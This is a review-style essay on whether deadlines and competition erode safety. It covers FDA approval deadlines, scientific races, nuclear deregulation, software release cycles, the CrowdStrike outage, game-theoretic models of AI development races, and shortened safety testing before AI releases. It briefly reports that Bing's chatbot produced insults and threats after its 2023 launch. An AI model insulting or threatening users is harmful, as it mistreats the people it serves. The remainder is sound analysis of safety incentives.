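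These results count against any claim that heavy pressure must wear away safety margins, but they also show how much it takes to prevent this. *It's time to step it up*, an article on safety investigations in healthcare, lists the conditions that high-reliability researchers emphasise: overlapping skills and responsibilities, room to exchange information, testing and training, and a range of perspectives. Cook and Rasmussen add that such organisations keep their safety limits fairly fixed, avoid sudden large changes in how they operate, and agree on how close they are to the limit. Outside regulators usually supervise them.

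Most of these conditions take time or money. Overlapping duties require more people than the task strictly needs, and training takes people away from the task. In the worked example, this is the difference between a team with 100 units of effort and one with 80. The carriers could therefore be very busy and still have slack, in the form of extra people and time for training. A navy can decide to pay for this slack, but a company close to its economic boundary will be tempted to save the money.

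Belonging to a disciplined organisation does not guarantee safety. The same navy sent the *Scorpion* to sea with SUBSAFE work undone. In 2005, Cook and Rasmussen named American commercial aviation as an example of a closely regulated, high-reliability industry, and Boeing began work on the 737 MAX six years later. The Berkeley group also chose organisations because they were successful, which creates the opposite bias to studying only accidents. Without less successful organisations to compare, it is hard to tell which of the carriers' habits kept them safe and which were just naval habits.

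### Is drift visible only in hindsight?

Safety researchers often call the slow movement towards Rasmussen's third boundary *drift*. Critics object that people usually recognise drift only after an accident, when they know where it was leading. Cook (2015), in *A brief look at Going Solid and the Dynamics of Safety*, thinks hindsight bias also leads reviewers to blame accidents on human error. Hollnagel similarly complains that people are expected to have been thorough whenever efficiency turns out to have been the wrong choice. Nobody investigates the thousands of times the same choice went well.

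One of Hollnagel's examples, from a 1931 safety manual, shows how easily an investigator could see drift where there was none. A man operating a circular saw lost his thumb because he pushed a board past the blade with his fingers instead of the stick provided. He said he had always done it this way, about twenty times a day for three months, or more than 1,500 times. By his own account, his behaviour had not changed, although an investigator could naturally assume that he had gradually become careless.

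The idea can also become circular. If only an accident reveals the boundary, an investigator can describe every accident as the end of a drift and every year without one as proof of a sufficient margin. Because Cook and Rasmussen allow the accepted limit to move inwards as well as outwards, almost any history would fit their model. They acknowledged that little or no work had been done on measuring where an organisation stood or how it was moving.

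The objection is much weaker where somebody wrote down the standard beforehand and recorded each departure from it. The Navy's deferred safety work and NASA's repeated waivers were on paper before the accidents, so anyone could have counted them at the time. Such a count shows that practice has moved away from the standard, but not how close an accident is, because the old standard may have been stricter than necessary.

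Firefighting is easier to detect in advance, since a company can measure how much of its planned early work it completes. Repenning and colleagues say the exact tipping point is hard to find, but they describe signs that a company is close to it. At one firm, design engineers said they had too few people and a lot of illness, while manufacturing engineers were working around the clock and many had left. A team in a short, harmless rush may show similar signs for a few weeks.

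## Does speed lower safety? Studies of deadlines, competition and short release cycles

Accident histories cannot show how often rushing causes harm, because they leave out the rushed projects that ended well. Some researchers have therefore compared large numbers of decisions, projects or workplaces under more and less pressure. They could not assign the pressure at random, so their results depend heavily on which comparison group they chose.

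### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid fees that let the agency hire more staff. In return, the FDA had to review nine in ten applications by a deadline, which was at first six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. After 1997 the twelve-month deadline fell to ten months. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

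Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved just before its review deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many were later withdrawn for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the most serious label warning. They first found these problems in 14% of the near-deadline drugs and 3% of the others. The FDA then pointed out mistakes in their data. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, admitted that his team had omitted four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records had missed many too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected rates were 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others.

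Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. One rate was almost five times the other before the correction and three times the other after it, so a few database entries can change the result considerably.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2011 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, first checked whether the deadline had changed the timing of approvals and found that it clearly had. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the likelihood fell almost twelvefold from the sixth month to the eighth. Before the limit, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

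The researchers then looked at drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs. These figures adjust for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and the manufacturer's experience. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the harm comes from rushing the end of the review, when the FDA settles the label warnings and the risk-management plan.

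One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review and are therefore more likely to run up against the deadline, but this is only partly convincing because the comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, which had taken even longer. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli raised a more serious challenge in *Time Enough for Safety*. They corrected what they considered clear errors in the data, added variables they thought the analysis had wrongly left out, and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so the critics were not disinterested, but that does not make their corrections wrong.

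Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this dispute by studying the calendar dates of approvals instead of each drug's own deadline. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8% would fall in December. In the United States the share was 15%, and across the European Union, Britain, Japan, China and South Korea it was 21%. No rule required the December increase, and the FDA counts its output by a fiscal year that ends in September. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers like to finish pending work before the year ends.

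Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The result was statistically stronger in Europe than in the United States. Drugs approved in the week before Thanksgiving also had more reports in the United States, but not in Europe, where Thanksgiving is not a holiday. Companies did not seem to be timing their weaker applications for a lax December review, since drugs due for a decision in December did not look riskier.

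The main weakness is that a popular drug attracts more reports because more people take it, but the American result held when the researchers allowed for how widely people used each drug. Their estimate that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is much less reliable, because it starts from reported deaths, and a report means only that somebody suspected the drug. Cohen and colleagues also could not measure how many patients gained from earlier access. If regulators are generally too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm.

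The December study makes it fairly likely that hurried reviewers let some additional safety problems through, although the size of the effect is uncertain. It also shows that a deadline can rush people without a rival, budget or penalty behind it. The end of December, like NASA's February 2004 launch date, mattered because people treated it as important.

### Scientists in a race

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied structural biologists, who compete to work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped*, a project that comes second is nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and its paper receives 21% fewer citations.

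These biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which makes the race unusually easy to measure. Teams report when they took their sample to a synchrotron, which produces the intense X-rays they need. As Clancy explains in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, Hill and Stein could therefore see when several teams were working on the same protein. They also did not have to rely on opinions of the work, because the archive has standard measures of quality, such as a structure's resolution and how well the model fits the data.

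The researchers estimated how important each protein structure had looked before anyone solved it. Structures that looked more important attracted more competition, and scientists solved them faster but less accurately.

Promising proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without a race. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at scientists whose jobs made them less concerned with publishing first. The pattern was weaker among these scientists, although the difficulty of the proteins should have affected them too. This comparison is the study's best evidence that racing lowered quality, though the two groups of scientists may differ in other ways.

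The researchers put the cost of improving the low-quality structures at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, a range wide enough to show that the estimate is rough. Much of this damage is repairable, since another team can determine the structure again. Ryan Hill himself points out that competition encourages effort and gets discoveries published sooner, so a race that lowers quality may still be worth having.

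### Firms that just meet a forecast

Stock-market analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and a company that falls short may see its share price drop sharply. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose shares fell 22% after it missed a quarterly forecast by one cent. A manager whose company is slightly below the forecast near the end of a quarter can try to get more work out of the staff or cut spending on areas such as maintenance and training.

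Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, compared injury rates at firms that met or barely beat their earnings forecast with rates at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample had 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 firms between 2002 and 2011, according to a summary reposted by Metroforensics (2017). About one worker in 24 was injured in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *new study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. With other factors taken into account, the first group's injury rate was 5% to 15% higher.

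The comparison group included both struggling and thriving firms, which helps rule out poor finances as the whole explanation. If they were, the firms that missed their forecasts should have had the most injuries. The extra injuries also coincided with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which would fit with managers pushing to meet their forecasts. But the study shows a correlation across firms and does not identify a specific safeguard, such as an inspection or a training day, that a manager cancelled to meet a forecast.

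Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* found lower injury rates at firms that more analysts followed, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers were more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. Analysts can both pressure firms to hit targets and subject them to outside scrutiny, and the two seem to have opposite effects on safety.

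### Nuclear plants that had to compete

The best evidence that competition need not harm safety comes from American nuclear power. Starting in the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

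Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this using difference-in-differences. She measured how safety changed at the nuclear plants that were sold and subtracted the change at the other plants over the same years. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that influenced all plants alike, such as a new federal rule. Several measures of safety improved after the sales, and the sold plants also generated more electricity.

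In her summary *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), she attributes this to the incentives of managers in a competitive market, who have an interest in avoiding safety incidents because a reactor that has to shut down has no electricity to sell.

The improvement may be smaller than it first looked. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) examined research that measured safety by unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods, the effects of the sales were much smaller and less significant. This weakens the claim that competition made plants safer, but it isn't evidence that competition made them more dangerous.

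Hausman's study counts against the idea that competition always lowers safety, but offers little evidence about what happens when a rival sets the schedule. Severe reactor accidents are so rare that researchers have to count lesser events, and an owner might work hard to prevent shutdowns while neglecting a defence that is needed once in fifty years. The new owners also faced market prices rather than a launch date, and the federal safety regulator still supervised them.

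The timing of the penalty probably explains part of the difference between these results. The owner of a faulty reactor starts losing money the day it shuts down. A drug reviewer gets credit for an approval immediately, but side effects may take years to appear and are hard to trace to a busy week in December.

### Why software teams release more often

Software developers go further and argue that releasing faster can make a product safer. *Continuous delivery* means keeping a program ready for release at all times, so that a team can send out small changes whenever it wants, sometimes many times a day. The older practice was to collect months of changes and release them together. Jez Humble and David Farley popularised the term in their 2010 book *Continuous Delivery*.

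In a typical version, a developer finishes a small change and submits it to a server, which builds the program and runs thousands of automatic tests. The change moves forward only if it passes them all. The team then sends the new version to a small share of users and watches for crashes and errors. This step is called a canary release, after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. If the error rate rises, the team restores the old version. Otherwise, everyone gets the new one.

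Small releases make mistakes easier to find and reverse, but they don't prevent them. Suppose a team makes fifty changes, each with a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. The expected number of faults is one, whether the team releases the changes together or separately. If it releases them all together, the chance of at least one fault is 64%, and when something breaks, any of the fifty changes could be the cause. If it releases them one at a time, each release has a 2% chance of a fault, and the team has only one new change to check when something breaks.

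Frequent releases can also reduce the pressure of each deadline, because developers can hold unfinished work if the next release is tomorrow. If it is a year away, they will push half-finished work into the current one. Shorter cycles can make firefighting worse, but continuous delivery is meant to reduce the work in each release through small changes and automatic tests. A company that shortens its cycle without adopting the tests gets the extra firefighting without the protection they provide.

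### What happened when releases sped up

In 2011, Mozilla switched its Firefox browser from releases many months apart to one every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. With the shorter cycle, users did not run into significantly more bugs after a release, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster. But when the browser crashed, it crashed sooner after the user had started it.

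This is mildly encouraging for rapid releases, since one might have expected much less testing time to produce many more bugs. But the comparison is weaker than Hausman's because it covers a single product over about two years and includes no similar browser that kept its old schedule. Other changes at Mozilla could have affected the result in either direction.

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme that now belongs to Google, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade. It asks how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how many releases cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers. Fast teams usually report better stability. In the 2024 edition, the fastest group said that about 5% of its changes caused a failure, compared with 40% in the slowest group. But of the two groups in between, the faster one reported a higher rate (20%) than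 the slower one (10%).

DORA's surveys, in which respondents describe their own teams, show that speed and stability can go together. Skilled people and good tests may explain both, so the surveys do not show that a badly organised team would become more stable if it released more often.

In the 2024 edition of DORA's report, a 25% increase in a team's use of AI was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in the amount of work it delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. DORA's researchers suspected that AI makes writing code so easy that developers submit larger changes, which would undo the main advantage of continuous delivery. In the 2025 edition, which had nearly 5,000 respondents, teams that used AI more delivered more work, but their releases still broke more often.

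### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of Windows, where a fault can stop the whole computer. It released new versions of the program in stages, and cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. But it sent small files describing newly discovered methods of attack to all customers at once, because attackers move quickly and a late update may be useless.

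On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out one of these files. According to the company's root cause analysis, published in August, the file required the program to examine 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed for months without effect, because earlier files had accepted any value in the last position. An automatic checker should have caught the new file, but a bug in the checker let it through.

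CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had crashed about 8.5 million computers by then. Many crashed again on every restart, before they could download the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

The CrowdStrike case only partly fits the idea of a permanent rush. The need for speed was constant, but there is no record that anyone skipped a test to meet a deadline. CrowdStrike had built the fast channel without staged release from the start. In its first review, the company said it had relied partly on the checker and partly on the success of earlier files, much as NASA had been reassured when shuttles returned with burnt O-rings.

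The crashes began within minutes, so a staged release that went to 1 per cent of computers first and then paused for an hour would probably have limited them to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced stages for these files and given customers more control over when they receive them. Some customers now get security updates slightly later, which leaves them open to attack in the meantime.

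### When fast release is safe

Three conditions seem to separate the cases in which speed did little harm from those in which it did a lot: failures show early, the damage is limited, and someone can undo the change. No study has tested the three together, so this is an inference from rather different fields.

Whether a fault is caught early depends on the length of the release cycle. If a team releases every six weeks and a fault takes a year to appear, eight more versions that may contain it will go out before anyone knows. Browser crashes show up within hours or days, but harm from a drug can take years to appear, so a regulator cannot simply approve drugs faster and correct its mistakes as it goes along.

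Staged release limits damage only if a failure among the first users doesn't spread to others and is common enough to notice. A fault that affects one computer in a million would not appear in a first stage of 85,000 computers about 92% of the time. The pause between stages is also a safeguard, and it is tempting to shorten. The shuttle had no equivalent of a small first stage, because every launch put a full crew at risk.

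Undoing a product's effects is often harder than withdrawing the product. Biologists can solve a protein structure again, and Mozilla can replace a bad version of Firefox. But CrowdStrike withdrew its file in little more than an hour, and the computers it had crashed stayed broken. Withdrawing a drug does not heal the patients it has already injured. The same difficulty affects the case for releasing AI models step by step, because a developer can switch off a model on its own servers but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

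## Race models: why competitors may cut safety even when all of them would rather not

The biologists who raced to publish protein structures, unlike the owners of nuclear plants, were competing for a prize that mostly goes to whoever finishes first. Several researchers have built mathematical models of such races, mostly with AI in mind. These models can show when a developer who wants to avoid a disaster would still cut precautions, but they cannot show that AI developers actually neglect safety.

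### The basic model

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

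A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by going just below *s* − *D*, and its AI would then work safely with a probability of about *s* − *D*. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works safely with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the second team. Overtaking does not pay as long as

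*s* − *D* ≤ (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. A higher level would let the second team overtake it, and a lower one would add risk for no benefit. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the enmity rises to 1, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

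Both teams may dislike this result. The table uses a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5.

| What the teams do | Leader's payoff | Second team's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take every precaution | 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Only the second team cuts, to just under 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Both cut until neither gains by changing | 0.4 | 0.2 | 60% |

Both teams do better in the first row than in the last. But if both promise to take every precaution, the second team can raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.8 by breaking the promise, and the leader knows this. The teams therefore need a way to enforce any agreement. At an enmity of 1, the second team would not want the agreement, because it gets nothing from the leader's victory.

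Armstrong and colleagues describe a race in which each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others, until none would gain by cutting further. If the leader then restores its precautions alone, it loses the race. This route to a permanent rush differs from firefighting because even a team with plenty of staff and no backlog could be unable to return to its old standard.

### More teams and more information

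A second number in the model, *μ*, sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, so when *μ* is small, a team can easily make up for a lack of skill by dropping precautions.

If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *es*. But the team would have won one race in *n* anyway, and in those races the cut only adds risk, an average loss of *ε*/*n* across all races. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, safety falls as *n* rises, so five teams will be much less careful than two.

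The next table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2.

| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

The researchers were surprised to find that the race in their model is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that knows nothing has to choose one level of precaution for every situation, while a leader who knows that a rival is close behind will drop most of its precautions. If enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

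Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters enough. Weak teams then take the most risk, but they are unlikely to beat a large field. In the other cases more teams mean more danger, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and to build trust.

### When regulation helps

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) asked when to force developers to take precautions. In their model, developers race through a series of rounds. Those who skip precautions work *k* times as fast but, with probability *p*, suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

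If the finish is near, the final prize matters far more than anything the developers earn along the way. When everyone skips precautions, the prize comes *k* times as fast, but a developer keeps it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group are better off taking precautions if *k*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently, if *p* is above 1 − 1/*k*.

Careful behaviour spreads by imitation, however, only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*k*). The threshold is higher because a reckless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half. If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

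When the risk that skipping safety leads to disaster is below 33%, rushing benefits the whole group, and regulation would only hold it back. Above 78%, developers are careful without regulation. Between the two, they rush even though they would all gain from being careful. Regulation helps only in this range. Careful developers do better in a long race than in a short one, because steady earnings matter more than the prize. Han and colleagues also found conditions in which society should encourage more risk-taking.

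In the main version of the model, only the reckless developer suffers the setback, but the researchers report much the same results when competitors share the damage. However, they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. If an accident also harms people outside the race, regulation could be worthwhile well below the 33% threshold.

### When rivals hold back

In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. It models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

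In one version of a winner-takes-all race model with two equally capable states, a state whose rival pauses should pause too if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, the state should pause only if it considers the catastrophe about 8.9 times as bad. Both states therefore race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9. Between these values, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes, and each state's choice depends on whether it trusts the other. If one state has a large lead, there can also be a range in which it pauses while the weaker one races to catch up.

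The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. But the paper's argument does not depend on the exact numbers. A state that fears catastrophe enough has a selfish reason to stop, so self-interest does not always favour racing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. The firms can race, or they can *pace*, slowing capability growth so that safety work can keep up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, and only pacing is stable when it is high. At levels in between, both are stable. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms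 make pacing more likely.

Fudenberg and Koh reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. They found that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, each team chooses once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to cut safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so they can also use the information to catch a rival that breaks its word. AI labs release new systems every few months, so repeated choice probably describes their situation better.

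Some firms might race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Elon Musk gave a similar reason in June 2025 for developing AI despite his fears. He had concluded that it was happening with or without him, and he would rather be a participant than a spectator.

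Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also found that if one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about acting alone. In Gan's model, three labs race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one lab follows the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

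The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario, not from measurements. Gan attributes most of the gap to the contest for the prize, and less to the fact that each lab bears only part of the risk it creates. This result partly follows from Gan's assumptions, because Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed speed. More surprisingly, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Real labs, however, publish late and keep some research private.

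Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that a first-mover advantage leads firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait in order to learn from a rival's experiments at the rival's expense.

### A race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of people play a race game based on Han's earlier models. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which advanced them one step, or unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

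Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%.

In further analyses, players were clearly more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the effect of position was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113). The researchers chose these analyses after seeing their first results, so the experiment needs to be repeated. Volunteers playing for small sums may also behave differently from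 companies, but their copying of unsafe choices fits the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues described.

### Safety that pays for itself

In all of these models, more safety means less speed, or at least fewer resources for it. This is often but not always true in practice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that safer designs can reduce performance, but adds that some design choices may improve both, and that safety is itself part of performance because nobody wants an unsafe system. Software teams that practise continuous delivery run automated tests partly because the tests let them release faster. A race threatens the safeguards that take time and help only in a rare accident, since a developer who wants to win will keep the ones that also improve speed or performance.

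In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager show that cheaper computing power could improve or reduce safety, depending on whether additional computing power improves safety or performance faster. They also find that if one developer cares much more about safety than the others, subsidising that developer may be better than subsidising its competitors.

Safety might also attract customers and staff. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield examined competition and cooperation between AI developers in 2019 without building a formal model. A bank choosing an AI system has reason to avoid one that leaks its records, and researchers who worry about AI may prefer a careful employer. If enough customers and staff behaved this way, developers would have to compete on safety, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top".

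*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a simple model of the effect on customers. In each round, the public has some chance of discovering a developer's unsafe methods, and if it does, the developer earns nothing from its products that round.

How much the threat of losing customers deters a developer depends on the size of the final prize and how far away it is. In one of Han and colleagues' examples of a short race, the market is worth 4 units per round, while the final prize is worth 10,000 units and takes 100 rounds to reach, which makes it worth 100 units per round. Losing all its customers for a round would barely matter to a developer. If the same prize were a million rounds away, it would be worth only 0.01 units per round, and the customers would matter far more. A company that needs revenue now therefore has a stronger reason to protect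 its reputation than one whose investors are waiting for a breakthrough.

Customers can reward safety only if they can tell whether a product is safe, and many AI labs disclose too little for outsiders to check. Even well-informed customers will mostly pay for protection that benefits them directly. A bank will pay to keep its records private, but it has little reason to pay extra for a test that makes a worldwide disaster slightly less likely, because it would get most of that benefit even if only other customers paid.

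### Races against nobody

A developer may also wrongly believe that it is in a close race. In the 2013 model, a leader with a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5 would choose a safety level of 0.8. If it mistakenly thinks its lead is 0.05, it will choose 0.1, just as it would if its lead were really that small.

The United States made this kind of mistake twice. In August 1939, Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and many scientists later joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. But Germany decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, partly because a bomb would have come too late to affect the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. He was the only scientist who resigned for this reason, and work continued after Germany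 surrendered in May 1945.

In the late 1950s, American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in a "missile gap". The Air Force and the CIA thought it might have several hundred intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, worked seventy-hour weeks on preventing a surprise attack and did not join the pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 an intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, when the United States had about forty. The government kept the estimate secret at first and did not slow its missile programme.

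In both cases the rush outlasted the reason for it. By then, people had built their careers and organisations around the project, and secrecy kept many of them from learning that the rival was not racing. But countries can also underestimate a rival. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it needed four years. The scientists who feared a German bomb in 1939 had good reason to, since German chemists had just discovered fission.

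AI companies have real competitors, which sell rival products in public. It is less certain that any of them could gain a lasting, decisive advantage by being first. Without that advantage, the prize for being first is smaller, and in most of these models so is the pressure to cut precautions. It is also harder to confirm that states are racing than that companies are, because governments can hide or exaggerate their programmes.

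The race may not be the main reason developers take risks. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that explanations based on incentives are overdone. It puts more weight on optimism, on getting used to extreme risk, and on people who talk about catastrophe without fully believing in it. It also questions the common argument that China will build dangerous AI first if American companies do not, because OpenAI's founders did not give that reason when they started the company.

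The book calls for development to stop, and its account of other people's motives is partly guesswork. But its explanation resembles Vaughan's account of how NASA's managers came to see a known danger as normal. If the explanation is right, an agreement that ended the race would remove the pressure but not the habit of accepting the risk.

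## Testing time and safety documents before AI releases, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers declared a "code red" in response. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft added one to its Bing search engine the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance. Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope. Bing's chatbot produced insults and threats, and ten days after its launch Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions, because the worst replies came late in long conversations.

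Competition clearly influenced these dates, much as Airbus's new aircraft had influenced Boeing's. It is less clear whether anyone cut a test to meet them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said some employees believed that Microsoft had put a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model into Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this at the time, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

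### From six months to a week

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about six months of safety work. Critics measure later releases against those six months. That figure slightly overstates how long GPT-4 was tested before the public used it, because Bing's chatbot was already running on an early version in February. But the long test was useful. A person familiar with the testing told the *Financial Times* that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, as Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* recounts.

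GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a single week, according to a July 2024 *Washington Post* article reprinted in the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party.

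A member of the preparedness team, speaking for OpenAI, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but thought a week was enough to complete the tests. He had foreseen the problem in April and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held dry runs before it received the final model and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A spokeswoman said OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

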